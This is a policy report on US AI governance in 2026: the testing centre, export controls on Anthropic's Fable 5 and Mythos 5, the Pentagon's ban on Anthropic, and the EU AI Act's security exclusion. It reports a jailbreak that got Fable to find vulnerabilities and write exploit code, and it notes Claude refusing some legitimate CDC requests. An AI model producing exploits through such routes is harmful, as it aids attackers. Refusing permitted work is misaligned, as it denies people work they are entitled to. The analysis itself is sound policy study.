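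Some legislators have considered moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with a finding that a product is unsafe. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience in national security. A move to the Pentagon would create a different conflict, because the centre would belong to one of the largest buyers of the technology it tests.

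Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed a more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million, take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI models. Leading developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The centre could refuse or withdraw an auditor's licence, which would be its first real policy lever. The September accord also relies on outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

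The draft met opposition over a different provision, which would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. The draft's sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

Going by Transformer's account, neither bill would require the NSA to consult the centre before deciding that a model is covered. To recover what it lost in June, the centre would need a right to take part in that decision, or at least to receive the NSA's reasons when the two disagree.

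### What the defence achieved

The centre has survived and still tests models. Reuters wrote in October that it plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and Transformer had earlier relayed reports that its role in voluntary standards would be "crucial". The lobbying by OpenAI and others may have helped the centre survive and keep a role. But Transformer also wrote that the centre was not under threat of closure, and an administration that wanted models tested had good reason to keep people who knew how to test them. Nobody can say how much the lobbying contributed without a record of what officials intended before the companies spoke to them.

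The centre's defenders had little success on the points they cared about most. The public reports had not resumed by 8 November, three months after Congress began asking about them, and the centre had neither a permanent director nor a larger allocation. The June committee vote on the smaller bill was an early step, and any bill that has not passed both chambers when the present Congress ends in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress and will be able to hold hearings on why the reports stopped. They will also be able to call the officials who gave the instruction, although Cairncross will no longer be one of those officials.

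## Export controls on Anthropic's models: did the test results matter?

The US centre's testers and the officials who can block a model's export both work for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed his order on AI security, Lutnick imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on 30 June. The centre had tested at least one of the models, so its findings could have affected both decisions.

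### How an export rule took a chatbot offline

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export licensing system for most commercial technology, including software and technical knowledge. BIS normally sets rules for whole categories of products, but it can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it a private notice, which officials call an "is-informed" letter.

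Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls on its models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies its legal bases as a section of the export regulations and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

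The restriction affected American customers because of the "deemed export" rule, under which giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A small group of officials could issue such a directive in an afternoon. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive on Anthropic's models as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

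The letter's legality is doubtful. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who said the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. A customer abroad receives the model's answers, but the model stays on the company's servers. American courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied, so the episode did not settle whether the powers cover such systems or whether speech protections apply to them.

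### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cyber work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers before the launch, and that they spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

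Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

Senior officials met the next morning and then held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that the jailbreak was narrow and asked for more time and information. Accounts of the ultimatum differ. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report, a senior White House official describes "begging them for hours to work with us", while a person close to Anthropic says the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm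 without details of the security concern, and both models were offline by 10pm.

On 26 June Lutnick let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. Four days later he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and on the release of future models, and to report malicious activity. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes these terms from Lutnick's letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the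 time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised "designated government partners" earlier access to its models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for government tests. That wording does not guarantee that the US centre will be one of them.

### Who took part

Politico, Transformer, Herrera and Nolan, and Quartz (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal, between them name these participants:

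| Participant | Reported part |
|---|---|
| President Trump | Authorised the controls and put Lutnick in charge of the response |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | Heard Amazon's warning, pressed Amodei to withdraw Fable, later pressed for its return |
| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Attended the meeting on 12 June, later pressed for the models' return |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Pressed Amodei to withdraw Fable, then negotiated with the company |
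| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Joined the calls, signed the letters and led the later talks |
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS | Joined some of the calls |
| National Security Agency | Reviewed Amazon's findings |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | Reported the jailbreak |
| David Sacks, venture capitalist and Trump adviser | Defended the controls in public |
| Ryan Baasch, National Economic Council | Pushed for terms friendlier to industry |
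| Chris Fall, head of the US centre | Received a briefing on the model, led technical meetings with other staff |

Formal responsibility had little to do with who led. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing. He became involved because Mythos might threaten banks and because businesses trusted him. Cairncross thought the Treasury was interfering too much, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

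Politico does not name Fall among the officials on the calls of 12 June. He appears three days later, when staff from the centre and Cairncross's office met Anthropic's security researchers in Washington. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that Lutnick dialled in from the G7 summit in France and that Cairncross did not take part.

### A dispute that a test could have settled

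Anthropic and the White House disagreed about how much Amazon's method would help an attacker. The method got Fable to point out several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Programmers need much the same help to repair software. In an open letter quoted in Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026), nearly 80 technical experts and chief executives made this point and asked for the controls to end.

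A tester can measure how much danger Fable adds by giving weaker models the same task. If they also succeed, withdrawing Fable does little to hinder criminals. Anthropic ran this comparison and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

These results favour Anthropic's view, but they come from a company that was losing customers every day the models were offline. Officials had some evidence of their own. A White House official told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", and three people familiar with the government's thinking said other companies had also raised concerns. Neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's reasoning is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA made the comparison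 with weaker models or only confirmed that the method worked.

The US centre was the obvious body to make that comparison in public, but it could no longer publish its assessments. The only public account of its findings comes from Anthropic, which says the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

### Did the centre's findings change anything?

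Transformer attributes the export decision to "a war of influence" among people the president listened to. On this account, the centre's test a few days earlier had little effect because nobody had to listen to the testers.

The sequence of events on 12 June supports this. Senior officials asked the NSA whether a company's claim was sound. Trump's order had just given the NSA the leading role in deciding which models are dangerous. If the centre's researchers already thought highly of Fable's safeguards, their opinion did not prevent the ban. But Anthropic does not say when they tested the old safeguards, and they may have done so only after the ban.

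Kessler gave Congress a different explanation. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, and named the centre. The centre's work might therefore have justified the controls. That could be consistent even with Anthropic's account, since testers can find that a model is dangerous and that its safeguards are strong. But Kessler did not tell the committee what the centre had concluded or when, and he had good reason to present a hurried decision as a considered one.

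Concern about foreign access could also explain the ban, in which case a test of Fable's safeguards was unlikely to change it. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also links the controls to fears that China had gained access to Mythos, although Semafor could not establish which organisation had gained access or how.

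The scope of the controls fits this explanation. Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, yet Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well. Mythos 5 also returned first, although it had fewer safeguards, and only to organisations on an approved list. If the jailbreak had been the officials' only worry, they would have had less reason to treat Mythos this way. The jailbreak probably still triggered the decision that week, since officials spent 12 June arguing with Amodei about it.

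Anthropic's behaviour mattered too. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that, according to an unnamed senior official, the company's reaction to the warning led to the controls. The administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic may have made officials less patient, but Sacks denied that they influenced the decision.

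There is a stronger case that the centre influenced the terms of release. Herrera and Nolan relay reports that officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could get past, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model. By the end of June, the government had accepted a classifier that stops one known technique nearly every time. Somebody had persuaded senior officials to ask for something achievable, plausibly in the technical meetings that Fall helped to lead. The centre also tested the new safeguards, and its approval may have given Lutnick the assurance he needed. When he announced the release, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

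There were other pressures to settle, however. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pushed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. One administration official warned Politico that a long dispute would mean that every developer needed the government's permission to release a model. Anthropic's researchers were also at the meetings and could have explained the limits of safeguards themselves. Officials had also made the basic demand before the meetings, when they told Amodei on 12 June to work with the government on the vulnerabilities.

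The centre therefore probably had little or no effect on the ban, and may have had a modest effect on how it ended.

### The papers that would decide it

Four sets of documents would allow a firmer answer:

- **The centre's test reports, with dates.** A favourable report from before 12 June would show that the administration overrode or ignored its own testers. An alarming one would support Kessler.
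- **The BIS file behind the letter.** It should contain whatever assessment Lutnick relied on, and it would show whether that came from the centre, the NSA or Amazon.
- **Drafts of the release terms from before and after 15 June.** If the demand for unbreakable safeguards disappeared after Fall's staff had commented on it, the centre deserves much of the credit.
- **Messages between the centre and Lutnick's office in the last week of June.** They would show whether Lutnick waited for the results on the new classifier or had already decided to lift the controls.

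As far as anyone has reported, members of the House committee had not seen any of these papers when they heard Kessler's answers. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Such letters also make it harder to credit or blame advisers, because the government doesn't have to publish its reasons, as it normally does for a public rule.

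### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) gives the model's advanced capabilities as the reason. OpenAI replied that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The administration later approved the release. Transformer describes the centre's part in both the delay and the approval as peripheral.

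The White House asked for GPT-5.6 to be limited to a short list of approved users, roughly what Lutnick allowed for Mythos 5 in the same week. Nobody has reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 that prompted the request, and a flaw in one company's safeguards cannot explain both restrictions. A general wish to control who first receives models with strong cyber skills could explain both, and Trump's order had already described a voluntary version of that arrangement.

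The comparison also weakens the idea that Anthropic suffered only because officials disliked it. OpenAI's model was delayed even though Altman had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product already in use and faced criminal and civil penalties if it refused. Hostility to Anthropic might explain some of that difference, and so might Amodei's refusal on 12 June to take Fable down.

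The two cases are not independent, because many of the same officials were involved and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The export power therefore gives companies more reason to comply with requests from the White House. It could do the same for a request from the centre, but only if Lutnick or his successor agreed to use it on the centre's behalf.

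## The Pentagon's contract terms and the absence of a civilian safety body

The Pentagon banned Anthropic's products three months before the export controls, and part of that ban is still in force. The dispute concerned autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. The public record shows no civilian testing body playing a role in it, whereas the US centre had at least a small part in the export dispute.

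A defence department can make AI policy without a new law by issuing directives to its staff and setting terms in its purchasing contracts. A supplier that objects to a term can negotiate, refuse the work or sue.

### The rules the Pentagon writes for itself

The main rule on weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers, but does not ban, weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain new weapons before development and again before deployment. Those officials all work in the Pentagon, and the deputy secretary can waive their review when the military need is urgent.

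President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI came with a governance framework for other national security uses. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* describes the framework's three parts: a list of prohibited uses, a list of high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and minimum steps for managing risk. One prohibition barred removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

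That framework is no longer in force. In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The administration's fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the old memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Trump's version still requires reliable, controllable systems and forbids unlawful surveillance, but EPIC objects that it gives agencies no comparable framework for protecting rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads Trump's June directives as a turn towards caution. The testing requirements partly support that reading, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies will write the test methods themselves.

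Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. Public accounts of the Anthropic dispute do not mention a new version, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

Congress created the Pentagon's own operational test office in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut its staff by about half in May 2025. The department and the cloud companies that host its AI models run security tests and evaluations on each new version before it goes into use.

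In an AI strategy memo dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He asked for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing among the possible "blockers" and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. On its face, that power extends to departmental rules such as Directive 3000.09.

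The same memo contains the demand that led to the dispute. It required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include standard language allowing "any lawful use", with a deadline of 180 days, or 8 July, and that order is still in force. The main American limits on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the secretary can rewrite, so a supplier who signs is relying largely on the Pentagon's own restraint.

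### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

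In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Dario Amodei then spent three months exchanging draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, implying that it was a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, implying that it was essential.

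Amodei refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

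### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic control. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces and is accountable for what they do, while a company answers to its owners. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax.

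The limits could also cause practical problems. Michael testified that in December Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer. If every supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would also have to remember which uses each model allowed. Refusals have already affected government work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

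Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. His argument on weapons was that the company believed, from its own training and testing, that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and a mistake could kill the wrong people.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency might, for example, lawfully buy records of where millions of phones have been. That was tolerable when nobody had enough analysts to read them all. A model that can turn the records into a profile of each phone's owner lets the agency do more with the same legal power, though nobody voted for the change.

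The Pentagon is right that a company should not have the final say over how an elected government fights. But somebody still has to measure whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer, and outsiders cannot check the tests behind Anthropic's claim about weapons. A gap in surveillance law is a matter for Congress. One supplier's contract is a poor substitute for legislation because the agency can buy a different model.

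Fortune (2026) reports that on 30 July the government's lawyers told the California court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon has trouble evaluating them. They meant that the Pentagon could not rule out hidden faults planted by a hostile supplier. This argument helps Anthropic more than they intended, because if the Pentagon cannot rule out planted faults, it would also struggle to rule out accidental ones in a model that chooses targets.

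### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, the first time the government had publicly done this to an American company. The laws are very similar, but the courts have treated them differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Effect on Anthropic | Shuts it out of contracts for national security systems | Removes its products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon |
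| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The second law could also lead to a wider ban across civilian agencies, but only after a review by several agencies.

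In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael wrote the four-page official justification after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. He warned of back doors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation. The government did not show how this could happen, and did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

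The appeals court in Washington looked at an earlier stage, when Anthropic trains the model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that building restrictions into Claude counts as "manipulating" it under the broader law, which depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic may be unable to alter the model now on the Pentagon's computers and still be able to train the next one to refuse certain tasks.

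Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she thought "manipulate" should be read in the same hostile sense as the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Otherwise, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. The article gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay.

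The judges disagree about motive. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the majority in Washington saw a contract dispute and noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits. The March email can support either view. It suggests that Michael did not really fear sabotage, as Lin observed, but also that he wanted a contract more than to silence a critic.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

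### Who could press the Pentagon

Courts have come closest to forcing a change, but their power here is limited. Lin wrote that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI supplier. Even if Anthropic won its whole case, it could only compete for contracts again, and Hegseth could still insist on his clause and buy from someone else. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is fit to control a weapon. In April the appeals judges refused to suspend the ban, partly because they did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

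Congress has more power than the courts but has used less of it. Statutory limits on autonomous weapons or bulk data would change the meaning of "lawful" in every Pentagon contract at once. Hegseth notified several committees of the designation, as the law requires, but did not tell them which milder measures he had considered. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) set out issues for legislators. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. The bill would give legislators information but would not settle the dispute over either use.

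Rival suppliers mostly strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. Amodei privately dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". If the alternatives are good enough, a buyer can avoid a limit that only one company insists on by switching suppliers.

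The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity. Former heads of the armed services, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations also filed in support. The panel still ruled for the Pentagon, and there is no sign that the OpenAI and Google staff changed their employers' terms.

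Anthropic's best leverage may have been its product, and no advisory body has anything comparable to withhold. In April, while the ban was in place, the company briefed officials on its Mythos model, and according to press reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA was starting to use it. Part of the Pentagon apparently wanted the model badly enough to work with a company that the department had called an unacceptable threat.

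### The missing testers

The US centre could have helped with the reliability question, since it already worked with Anthropic and, through TRAINS, with the Pentagon's AI office. There is no public evidence that it did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California names only the department and cloud companies as evaluators of the military's Claude models, and the Clearinghouse docket lists no brief from the centre or any other government testing body. Officials may have asked the centre for advice in private, and a TRAINS agenda from that winter on targeting or surveillance would show that they had.

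The law gave a civilian safety body no formal role. Before designating a supplier under section 3252, the secretary must consult officials of his own department, and Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. He does not have to consult anyone outside the department. Even a right to be consulted might not have helped much. The Pentagon admitted to procedural errors under section 3252, and the appeals court excused its failure to follow the required steps under section 4713 as harmless. A court could likewise find it harmless if the Pentagon ignored a safety body's right to comment.

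The centre had also published no findings relevant to the dispute. Its known tests of American models mainly measure what an attacker could do with them. They do not show how often a model would misidentify a target, or how much it would gather about Americans nobody had asked it to watch. Measuring either requires realistic military data and scenarios, which the Pentagon controls.

Political pressure may also explain the centre's silence after the ban. The president had publicly condemned Anthropic, so after 27 February a civilian office in his administration would have needed unusual courage to report that the company was right about its model's limits. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, which can only have made such a report harder. But this pressure does not explain the centre's absence during the three months of negotiation before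 the ban. The lack of a consultation right and of relevant tests explains that better.

Trump's June memorandum continues the pattern, as the commerce secretary is not among its 15 addressees. It directed the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence to draft standard test methods for national security AI by early October and submit the drafts to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The White House planned to move some of the centre's officials to those two offices, so they may still see the drafts, but as White House staff.

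Britain's Ministry of Defence has fuller written rules on AI but keeps the checking largely in-house. JSP 936, its November 2024 directive on dependable AI, makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for making sure projects meet the ministry's ethical principles. The riskiest projects need approval from higher up in the ministry. Military lawyers review new weapons. An ethics panel that includes outside experts advises the ministry but cannot stop a project. Parliament's defence committee can question ministers about the results. UK AISI has no known role in deciding whether a British military system complies with the rules.

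## Where the European Union, France, Japan and Australia put the task

The European Union's AI Act lets one office supervise the companies that make the most powerful models, but excludes military and intelligence uses from that office's oversight. France, Japan and Australia gave their testing bodies no power over companies, and each country connected its own to the rest of government in a different way.

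### The European AI Office and its limits

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose models, which other firms build into their own products. Providers of the riskiest models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, test them against deliberate misuse and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither UK AISI nor the US centre has comparable powers.

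None of this lets the office tell a defence ministry what to do with a model. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). The exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The article also does not affect each government's powers over national security.

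The AI Act doesn't define national security. The EU's Court of Justice has described threats to national security as those that could seriously destabilise the state or society, such as terrorism. Ordinary public security, which the Act does cover, concerns the more general and permanent risk of crime and disorder. Police and intelligence agencies often work together on the same case, so a supplier may not know in advance whether the Act will cover its system.

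### When an army uses a civilian model

*Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems with more than one use. Suppose a company sells hospitals a system that summarises documents, and an army buys the same system to sort intelligence reports. The army's use falls outside the Act, even if the army modifies the system. The company must still meet any duties the Act attaches to the version it sells to hospitals.

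If the army then lends the system to the police for a criminal investigation, the Act applies to the police for as long as they use it, and they have to make sure the system complies. If the company had marketed the system to both the army and the police from the start, it would have to make the system comply. Even then, the Act would not restrict the army's own use.

The AI Office can therefore affect a defence ministry only indirectly. If it makes a provider fix a dangerous fault in a general-purpose model, the army's copy may improve too. In her Verfassungsblog article, the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers that serve both markets to need at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. The Act's preamble does not require two versions, because an army can buy the compliant one, and she doubts that a separate security product would be profitable.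 But a ministry may want a model with fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, and the Act allows a company to make one solely for military use.

### How governments obtained the exclusion

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, excluded only systems for military purposes. National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, added an exclusion for national security. By March 2022 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, had criticised the wording on defence that Slovenia proposed while it chaired the Council (ECNL, 2022). It objected that the text left unclear whether the Act would cover a system that a firm developed on its own initiative to sell to armies, and whether the exclusion extended to military work without lethal force, such as peacekeeping.

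France defended the exclusion most strongly. For *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained minutes of closed meetings of member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France. The journalists say France engineered the changes to the law, but "maintained" suggests that France was protecting a clause already in the Council's draft.

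The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that several member states had wanted the exemptions. The European Parliament, which had to agree to the final law, adopted its own position in June 2023.

Before talks in October 2023, Spain, which then chaired the Council of the European Union, offered ambassadors two narrower versions of the exclusion clause in a note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). One said only that the Act did not affect governments' responsibilities for defence and national security, "in line with EU law". The other kept the exclusion for defence but used more flexible wording for national security. Either would probably have left judges more room to decide whether a particular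 use was exempt.

The final negotiations began on 6 December 2023 and took more than 36 hours, the first 22 without a break. ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) complains that the Council's negotiators pressed Parliament, after a night without sleep, to accept compromises on national security that preparatory meetings had not discussed. National security was on the agenda for the October talks, so the subject can hardly have surprised Parliament, though the wording of the compromises may have.

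The exclusion in the deal announced that week looks narrower than the one in the law. According to the summary in eucrim's *AI Act*, the deal excluded systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. The summary mentions national security only as a matter for member states, whereas the final Article 2(3) also excludes systems used exclusively for national security. Either the summary was incomplete or officials widened the clause when they settled the details over the following weeks.

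"This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," a source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues about the dispute over security agencies. The governments had a strong legal argument, because the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. They were also unanimous, while Parliament was contesting several other issues at the same time. One was the rules for general-purpose models, which the AI Office enforces. France, Germany and Italy wanted to replace these rules with codes of conduct, but Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed, Agence Europe reported. No published document shows that Parliament gave way on security agencies in exchange for these rules.

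### Whether the exclusion will hold

The exclusion in Article 2(3) may go further than EU law allows. In a 2020 case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the Court of Justice ruled that governments could use national security to escape EU rules only for activities they carried out entirely themselves. The rules still applied when governments required private companies to take part. Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion may conflict with this ruling because it also covers private companies. A court could narrow the exclusion, but only after someone brings a case.

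In the meantime, EU data protection law still covers many security systems that use personal data first collected by companies or the police. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that national constitutions also protect people, and he expects the exemptions to make little practical difference. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussels, was less reassured, because oversight mostly begins after the harm and the people affected often cannot complain. Her objection applies particularly to secret systems.

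There is little evidence yet of how governments will use the exclusion. Hungary banned Pride events and used facial recognition on people who protested. Campaigners asked the Commission to take legal action, but Hungary had not invoked national security to justify these measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*.

### What the data protection supervisor and the campaigners wanted

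The AI Office could not object to the national security exclusion because negotiators were still designing the office. The closest thing to an official adviser was the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The Commission must consult the EDPS on proposed laws that affect such data. This duty had limited value here because it applies to the Commission, and the Council added the exclusion later.

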